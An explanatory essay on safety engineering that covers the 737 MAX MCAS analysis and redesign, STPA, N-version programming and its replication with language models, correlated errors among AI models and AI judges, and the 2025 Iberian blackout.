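### Where Boeing's analysis went wrong

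Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. AirInsight reports that Boeing therefore did not have to examine the failure with an FMEA or a fault tree, which are required only for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic. Those analyses were the most likely to correct the preliminary severity rating. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the rating was also not severe enough to require a second sensor, which explains why MCAS relied on one.

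The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB that crews would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could restore level flight with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing said, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing followed guidance that pilots respond within three seconds. An international panel that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

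Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In 2012 two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a steep, tightening turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, because the aircraft went too fast to recover. An engineer then asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots fast enough, or whether the rating for that manoeuvre should be catastrophic. Boeing settled on hazardous, on the condition that pilots had training to recognise the problem. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result, and the committee found no sign that Boeing had shared any of them with the FAA. (The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, which is severe on both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes the internal records directly.)

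The original MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near stalls at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Part of the increase made up for the stabiliser's weaker effect at low speed. But the higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time matter more. At 0.27 degrees per second, a 0.6-degree command ends after 2.2 seconds, before most pilots would have responded, while a 2.5-degree command runs for more than 9 seconds.

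Accounts differ on how well Boeing tested the larger command. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the full movement in a simulator, and that a new evaluation after the 2016 change did not change the rating. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). That is a third of the full command. Even if Boeing's account is right, one full movement is a much easier test than the repeated movements the accident crews faced.

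About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the larger limit, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official, who did not know about the larger limit, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. The removal made pilots less likely to have the knowledge of MCAS that the engineer had asked about in 2012.

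The simulator tests also left out the alarms, because Boeing imitated an MCAS failure by moving the stabiliser directly, without feeding in a false angle of attack. The test pilots had to deal with a moving trim wheel and a heavy column, but no stick shaker and no warnings about airspeed or altitude. MCAS also stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again later, whereas the runaway procedure described continuous movement. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment considered how all these signals together would affect a crew. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Anchorage Daily News reports Lion Air had not bought.

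Boeing's engineers considered the fault that later caused the crashes. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS commands, another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty reading. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, although it had no such function. Another colleague did not consider the repeated commands a safety problem, but added that a pilot who struggled against them might gradually end up far out of trim. Attendees at a meeting that month decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activation "no worse than" a single one, assuming that the pilot would fully cancel each command before the next.

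Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had less power over the stabiliser, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### Three limits on the redesigned MCAS

Without MCAS, the MAX does not meet the rules on column feel, so Boeing limited the system instead of removing it. According to Boeing, MCAS now operates only if both sensors agree, responds to a false reading only once, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot counteract it with the column.

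The first limit prevents one false reading from starting MCAS. If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees. With only two sensors, the computer cannot identify the faulty one, but it does not need to because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA confirmed in tests that the aircraft's stall behaviour is acceptable with MCAS on or off. The comparison does not detect the fault if both sensors are wrong by similar amounts.

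The second limit stops MCAS from repeating its command each time the pilot corrects it. After one activation, the angle of attack has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again, and releasing the trim switch no longer resets it. If a pilot interrupts a command, MCAS may continue afterwards, but its movements during one period of high angle of attack cannot total more than 2.5 degrees. The limit matters most when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor. MCAS then continues with the other sensor alone, and if that one also fails, the worst result is a single command.

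The third limit covers several activations in a row. The computer compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first acted, and switches MCAS off if the difference becomes too large for the elevator to overcome. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to be needed. Of the three limits, it most directly protects the pilot's ability to control the aircraft, which the original objective left out.

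None of the limits depends on why a reading is false or on how quickly the crew reacts. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

### How much a second analysis changed

Many more people examined the aircraft during the redesign, which also tested the original safety analysis. The FAA alone spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. It found a possible fault in the flight computers that could drive the stabiliser nose-down, requiring the crew to stop it in time. This fault had played no part in either accident. Boeing reclassified it as catastrophic and added a monitor so that each computer checks the other's trim commands. The reviewers also found that some of the stabiliser's wires were too close together to meet a 2007 rule.

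The analyses contained errors. The FAA's advisory panel found inconsistent probabilities in a draft of the new MCAS fault trees, and a design error in a monitor that another fault tree relied on. Boeing had also not formally considered how MCAS and the trim system would interact with the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, though it later supplied the missing work.

This comparison exaggerates how unreliable such analyses normally are, because the second group found more with the help of far more time and two accidents to learn from. The 2012 simulator session is a fairer comparison, though a tiny one. Two professional test pilots from the same company faced the same failure, and their experiences pointed to different severity ratings. The analysis is probably least reliable where it depends on human behaviour. In 2002, the FAA and industry warned in a joint study that no method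 existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and in 2019 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to develop validated methods.

### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with something that fails. The repeated MCAS commands began with a bad sensor, but the reset rule made them so dangerous, and that rule worked as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers from parts that work as intended as well as from broken ones.

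Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the MCAS nose-down command, these are:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The aircraft approaches a stall and the column stays too light |
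| It is harmful in the circumstances | MCAS trims down in normal flight because a sensor reads high |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS trims down again five seconds after the pilot has corrected it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The stabiliser moves further than the elevator can overcome |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, including false beliefs. Pilots are controllers in the diagram too, so their commands go through the same four tests. Using the cut-out switches is the right response to a runaway stabiliser, but it is unsafe if the aircraft is already so far out of trim that the crew cannot easily turn the hand wheel. A list of broken parts would not include this hazard, which the Ethiopian crew may have faced.

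This case is poor evidence that STPA would have prevented the crashes, because everyone who applies the method to MCAS today already knows what to look for. An ordinary FMEA would very likely have caught the dependence on one sensor if the "major" rating had not made the analysis optional. Boeing's engineers noticed the repeated commands without either method but misjudged how pilots would cope. STPA might have forced them to write down their assumption about pilots, though they could still have accepted it. STPA is better used alongside FMEA than in place of it, and because it produces no probabilities, a manufacturer would still need something like a fault tree to show that a failure is rare enough.

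FMEA and STPA differ more when the controller is learned, such as a neural network. The individual numbers in a network do not have recognisable failures, so an FMEA has to treat the whole network as one component that sometimes gives a bad command. How often this happens is hard to estimate, because conditions in use may differ from those in training. The STPA table is easier to keep, since a nose-down command is dangerous in the same circumstances whether a fixed rule or a network issues it. The last step of STPA becomes harder, however, because engineers often cannot tell from a network why it would give that command.

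Further training can also undermine an analysis that was once sound. Boeing knew that it had changed the controller, and by how much, when it raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but a network that keeps learning can change its behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. Engineers therefore need either to repeat the analysis after each change or to set fixed limits on the network that hold whatever it learns.

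## Twenty-seven versions of one program: when redundant parts fail together

The redesigned MCAS can switch off when its two sensors disagree, but a function that must keep working needs at least three channels, each a complete path from measurement to output. A voter compares the three outputs and uses a result that at least two of them share.

Suppose each channel fails with probability p when the system needs it. The voted system fails if two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

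P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.001, P is about 3 in a million, so three channels are over 300 times as reliable as one. But this holds only if the channels fail independently.

The beta-factor model is a simple correction for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel at once:

P ≈ 3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

If β is 5%, the first term is 2.7 in a million and the second is 50. The system fails about 53 times in a million, about 18 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A vote among five channels would nearly eliminate the first term but leave the second unchanged, so extra channels cannot make this system more than 20 times as reliable as a single one. Reducing β helps much more than adding channels. The model is crude because a real cause may disable only two of the three channels, and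 engineers often have little data for estimating β.

### Lufthansa flight 1829: a wrong majority

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in the rain. It was Lufthansa flight 1829 to Munich (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors of the same type. According to Airbus's analysis in the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, all three worked at take-off, but two froze during the climb and then read about 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, whatever the aircraft did.

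The A321's flight computers prevent stalls by lowering the nose when the angle of attack passes a limit, and this limit falls as the aircraft speeds up. The frozen readings were harmless until the limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, even though the co-pilot was pulling back on the sidestick. The captain took over, pulled the sidestick all the way back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower.

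The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. When two sensors agree, the average lies one third of the way from them to the third sensor, so the third is twice as far from the average and reaches the threshold first. About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected the only sensor that still worked. That rejection did not start the descent, because the computers were already calculating with the first two sensors and using the third only as a check. The check had failed earlier, when it left both frozen sensors in use.

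The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold the aircraft level. On the technicians' advice, the crew first switched off the unit that processed the working sensor, which changed nothing. Nearly an hour after the descent, they switched off the unit for one of the frozen sensors. With only one unit left in the vote, the computers turned off the stall protection and the aircraft flew normally again. A month later, Airbus issued an emergency procedure instructing pilots to switch off two of the three units.

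The manufacturer's examination of the sensors, with investigators present, found no damage, contamination or defect that explained the blockage. All three sensors were of the same design and had met the same weather. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) quotes the European regulator's finding that this type appeared more susceptible to adverse conditions than a newer one from another maker. The FAA later made replacements compulsory. Its proposal covered the captain's and first officer's sensors, so an aircraft could keep an older type in the third position. Mixing types makes the same weather less likely to stop all three sensors, but two identical ones can still outvote the third.

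### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Software does not freeze or wear out, but three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Hardware redundancy works because parts wear out independently, while design faults may not occur independently, according to the abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write the same program from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Airbus had used two programs written this way to control the flaps and slats of its A310.

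John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested whether such programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine radar points, check 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Researchers had already used the specification in an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program.

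Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their 241 yes-or-no outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
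|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the programs failed independently, some would still fail on the same case by chance. The probability that at least two fail on a case is 1 minus the probability that none fails, minus the probability that exactly one fails, all calculated from each program's failure rate. Over a million cases, this predicts 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation is about the square root of 127, or 11, so the observed number is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence with 99% confidence.

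More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Three points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so programmers can make the same mistake without copying from one another or attending the same classes.

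A theory by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, which Knight and Leveson cite, explains how separate work can still produce joint failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. One program's failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, but the rate at which two programs fail together is the average of θ²:

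average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program's failure rate is 0.001, as in the first example. But two programs fail together on 100 inputs in a million instead of 1, and a vote among three fails on 280 instead of 3. The vote is still better than a single program, which fails on 1,000.

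### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Almost five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and his colleagues argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can also fail on the same inputs. The critics also called the 1986 testing inadequate, but the 200 tests were only an entry requirement after the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in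 the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

The critics thought a six-page specification was too short to allow much variety, whereas UCLA's had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson countered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less freedom. Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree. This matters for systems that can safely stop when their programs disagree, such as railway signals that turn red, but it matters less here because two programs that are wrong about the same yes-or-no output must agree. Repeating the vote output by output gave identical results.

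Knight and Leveson were defending their own study in the reply, but a NASA experiment supports them. Four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's, and the analysts, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The use of students is still a weakness of the 1986 study, though UCLA used students as well. Knight and Leveson report that a programmer with more than ten years' professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

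### How much diversity still helps

Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming is useless. In their reply, they report an average failure rate of 700 in a million for one program and 40 in a million for a vote among three. Based on the failure counts in their first paper, the rate for the vote would be only about 1 in a million if the programs failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the reported rates correspond to a β of about 6%. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 6,000 to 200 in a million.

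Part of the 1986 gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused just over half of all the failures. An engineer who could identify one of the six programs that never failed would have done better to use that program alone.

A gain of this size may be worthwhile for ordinary software, but it is hard to use as proof that a system meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. Three independent channels would meet the limit comfortably, but if they can fail from a common cause, β would have to be below 0.01%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to count.

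### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Large language models, AI systems that generate text and program code, have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 models in place of the students. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million cases. The programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

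Most of these joint failures came from the same mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program again caused more than half of the failures, and without it the average for a single program would be 173. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 cases and at most 419, so voting removed almost all failures except those caused by the shared mistake.

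Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor hopeless. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% if the same model wrote all three. Five programs did hardly better than three. Asking the models to reason step by step or find an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a backup is most useful.

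Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

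Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions and have the same gaps. They also learn by similar methods. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same developer or architecture, and they cite work in which researchers translated one model's internal representations of text into another's. These findings make shared training a likely cause, but they do not measure how much of the overlap it explains. Models can also fail together because a question is hard or has a tempting wrong option, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. And a mistake in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error.

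Better models may still fail together. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear which trend will continue.

### Using one model to check another

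A checking model misses an error if it makes the same error. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%, of the questions. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as in the data from Kim and colleagues. They then give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of the questions, so nine times as many errors go undetected. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

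A larger panel has the same ceiling as extra channels in the beta-factor model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

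*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Earlier studies of human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but because those figures come from separate research, they may not be directly comparable.

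Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning. The results for mixed groups of programs suggest that checkers from another company help somewhat. A better check uses different evidence, such as running the code, measuring the result or looking up the law. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that averages can hide the value of such a check. The check can change the result only when the vote is close, so one that seems to add little overall may still be very useful in those few cases.

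### Copies of a controller share its objective

Identical copies protect against a broken part, and separately written programs also protect against some design mistakes, but neither protects against an objective that leaves something out. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash was instructed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If three copies had voted, all three would have chosen the same amount. Twenty-seven programmers given the same instructions would also have written programs that ignored the price, and more careful work would have made their programs agree more closely.

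Redundancy can prolong a side effect by keeping a controller running after a fault that would otherwise have stopped it. An AI model that checks only whether the program sold the right share of volume would approve each sale. A useful check needs a separate requirement, based on what the controller might damage. The exchange's Stop Logic was able to interrupt the selling because its rule concerned the price.

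## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal: many controllers with too little margin between them

Unlike the channels in a voting system, which do one job for one owner, the power plants on a national grid have many owners. Each plant has its own controllers, but it also affects the voltage that the others measure. On 28 April 2025, this link turned a rise in voltage into a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

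ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. Its briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single cause. Many of the controllers involved did what their settings and the Spanish rules prescribed.

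### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage rises too far above its nominal value, it can damage equipment.

Grid voltage swings from positive to negative and back 50 times a second. Coils in motors and transformers store energy during part of each swing and return it a moment later. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), runs machines and heaters. Reactive power does no lasting work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

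A transmission line supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A lightly loaded line therefore supplies more than it absorbs, and something else has to absorb the surplus. *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, notes that regional solar power leaves Spain's 400 kV lines very lightly loaded.

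Conventional power stations can do this with a feedback loop that measures the voltage and corrects it within a fraction of a second. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they did so by hand. Wind and solar plants were the third option.

### A rule with no term for the voltage

Most Spanish wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, traces this rule to a royal decree of 2014. The rule specifies a power factor, pf, which determines the proportion:

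reactive power = active power × √(1 − pf²) / pf

At a power factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 0.203. A group of plants producing 1,000 MW therefore absorbs 203 Mvar. If the plants cut their output to 500 MW, they absorb only 102 Mvar. The remaining 101 Mvar stays on the grid and raises the voltage until other equipment absorbs it.

A plant at a fixed power factor measures only its own output, not the grid's voltage. It can therefore meet its objective perfectly while making a high voltage worse, by absorbing less reactive power just when the grid needs it to absorb more. EPRI points out that Spain had for years required these plants to be able to control the voltage, but rarely used that capability.

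The grid still depended heavily on the fixed-power-factor plants, even though their controllers did not respond to voltage. Just before the final voltage rise, they accounted for almost all the reactive power that power plants in southern Spain were absorbing. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025), citing the panel's findings, reports that they were absorbing about 2,300 Mvar and the conventional units only 74.

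### From an oscillation to a collapse

Generators across continental Europe turn in step, but power can swing back and forth between regions. Two such oscillations occurred in the half hour before the blackout. The first, at 12:03 p.m., completed 0.63 cycles per second and came from power converters in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was slower and was a well-known type of swing between distant parts of the European grid.

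The Spanish and French operators damped both oscillations by reconnecting lines, reducing Spain's exports to France and switching the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow. The first two measures had the side effect of raising the voltage. The reconnected lines supplied reactive power, and the smaller exports reduced the current in other lines, so those lines absorbed less reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations made the voltage dip. At 12:32, the voltage was still below 420 kV and within the permitted range, and 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

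The rest took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW; smaller ones reduce theirs or disconnect, removing another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
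| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The link's controller kept the flow constant, so the link was still sending power to France while the peninsula was running out of it. Constant flow was a sensible objective during the oscillations, but the controller had no exception for a collapse.

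Some of the sequence remains unexplained. The voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but Alalem Albustami and Taha note that the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of that rise. According to pv magazine, the panel also lacked the records it needed to determine why some plants disconnected.

### The margin between operating and disconnecting

Portugal limited the voltage on its 400 kV grid to 420 kV, while Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At Spain's upper limit, some generators therefore had a safety margin of 5 kV and others had none. Under Portugal's limit, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV.

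This comparison doesn't explain the first disconnection. The Granada transformer disconnected when its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, which even Portugal would have allowed. Its protection measured the voltage on the other side, where the nominal value is 220 kV, and acted without delay at 242 kV, 10% above nominal. The transformer's fixed setting made the voltage on that side higher in proportion, so it reached the threshold when the 400 kV side was only 4.5% above nominal. An operator watching the 400 kV side could not see that the other side had no margin left. A limit of 420 kV would not have prevented the disconnection by itself, although it might have led operators to keep the voltage lower beforehand.

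ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the last readings near Badajoz as between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, also within Spain's limit. The panel found that many protection settings across the country did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. Some plants disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, and others reacted instantly to voltage rises that might have passed.

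Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026), which reproduces a chapter of the panel's report. Under the official European classification, this becomes a violation only after 30 seconds, so that definition would also have missed the problem.

### Protection that endangered the other plants

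An overvoltage relay disconnects a plant when the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set delay. This is sound run-time monitoring for the plant's owner, with disconnection as the fallback. But a disconnected plant no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises at every plant nearby.

The Granada plants were absorbing 165 Mvar when they disconnected, more than twice the 72 Mvar that corresponds to a power factor of 0.98 at 355 MW. The Badajoz plants were absorbing about 202 Mvar. High voltage was a common cause of these disconnections, and each one pushed the voltage closer to the next relay's threshold, much as the selling program in the 2010 flash crash could raise its own next quota.

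Alalem Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism in a simulated grid with 26 large renewable plants. They started the most exposed plant 1% of nominal voltage below its relay's threshold and then reduced the plants' output as on the day. When the first plant disconnected, it took 173 Mvar of absorption with it and raised the voltage at other plants by up to 1.1%. They then changed one condition at a time:

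| Condition changed | Large plants disconnected before the area separated | Time from first disconnection to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| No reduction in output | 0 | No separation |
| Renewable plants control the voltage | 0 | No separation |
| Other equipment replaces the lost absorption at once | 6 | 40 seconds |
| Smallest initial margin is 2% | 14 | 9.9 seconds |
| Smallest initial margin is 3% | 4 | 17.2 seconds |

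"Separation" here means the area lost its connection to the rest of the grid. Larger margins slowed the cascade but did not save the area, while voltage control prevented the cascade. The researchers had to adjust the grid considerably to make it resemble Spain's, for example by adding a surplus of reactive power. Even then, the voltage rose more slowly than in the real blackout, and a different plant disconnected first. The simulation is good evidence for how the cascade spread, but weaker evidence that any one change would have prevented the blackout.

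Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to frequency, which falls below 50 cycles per second when a grid loses generation and the remaining generators slow down. Spain's scheme then disconnects pumps, followed by customers once the frequency reaches 49, until supply and demand balance again. On 28 April, however, plants were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the current in the lines. In the simulation, the scheme shed 6,600 MW in half a second while voltages at the plants reached up to 31% above nominal, and the last ten plants disconnected.

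The panel's simulations showed that more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Many early commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia.

### Causes and recommendations

The panel arranged its findings in a root-cause tree. The cascade of disconnections led to the blackout, and the fast voltage rise, the loss of absorption and the small margin led to the cascade. Each of these three had causes of its own. The loss of absorption was both a result of the disconnections and a cause of further ones, so the tree is less tidy than the fault tree for MCAS, in which every step led from a cause towards the crash. According to Power Magazine, none of the factors would have caused the collapse alone.

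| What contributed | What the panel recommends |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants did not respond to voltage | Switch them to voltage control wherever possible |
| Conventional plants gave too little support | Show operators the available reserves of reactive power in real time |
| Operators connected shunt reactors by hand | Automate the switching |
| Spain's limit was close to the disconnection thresholds | Keep the voltage between 380 and 420 kV |
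| Plants changed their output abruptly | Smooth out rapid changes |
| Protection disconnected plants too early | Check the settings, and require small solar systems to withstand brief high voltage |
| Emergency plans relied on frequency | Add responses to fast changes in voltage |

The panel considered all of this technically feasible already. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

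### Who was responsible

The panel did not assign liability, and others dispute it. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, maintained that power plants had not provided the expected reactive power. EPRI quotes it as stating, "Our network did not fail." Aelec, the association of Spain's large utilities, blames Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Aelec's president argues that the operator ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional generators that turn in step with the grid) despite repeated warnings about voltage. According to Strategic Energy, renewable energy associations replied that the law had not allowed their members to take part in voltage control.

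The panel's evidence partly supports each side. That morning, several conventional generators met their reactive power targets in less than 75% of samples. However, the panel did not conclude that they had broken the rules, which set no required speed of response and no financial penalty. A generator could also comply by meeting its target in nine of the twelve samples in an hour, so it could be off target for roughly 15 minutes, much longer than the minute and a half that the final collapse took.

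A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. The operator, Red Eléctrica, found a replacement for the night but concluded in the morning that it did not need one for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which makes this decision look poor in hindsight, but they don't establish that Red Eléctrica could have known this at the time.

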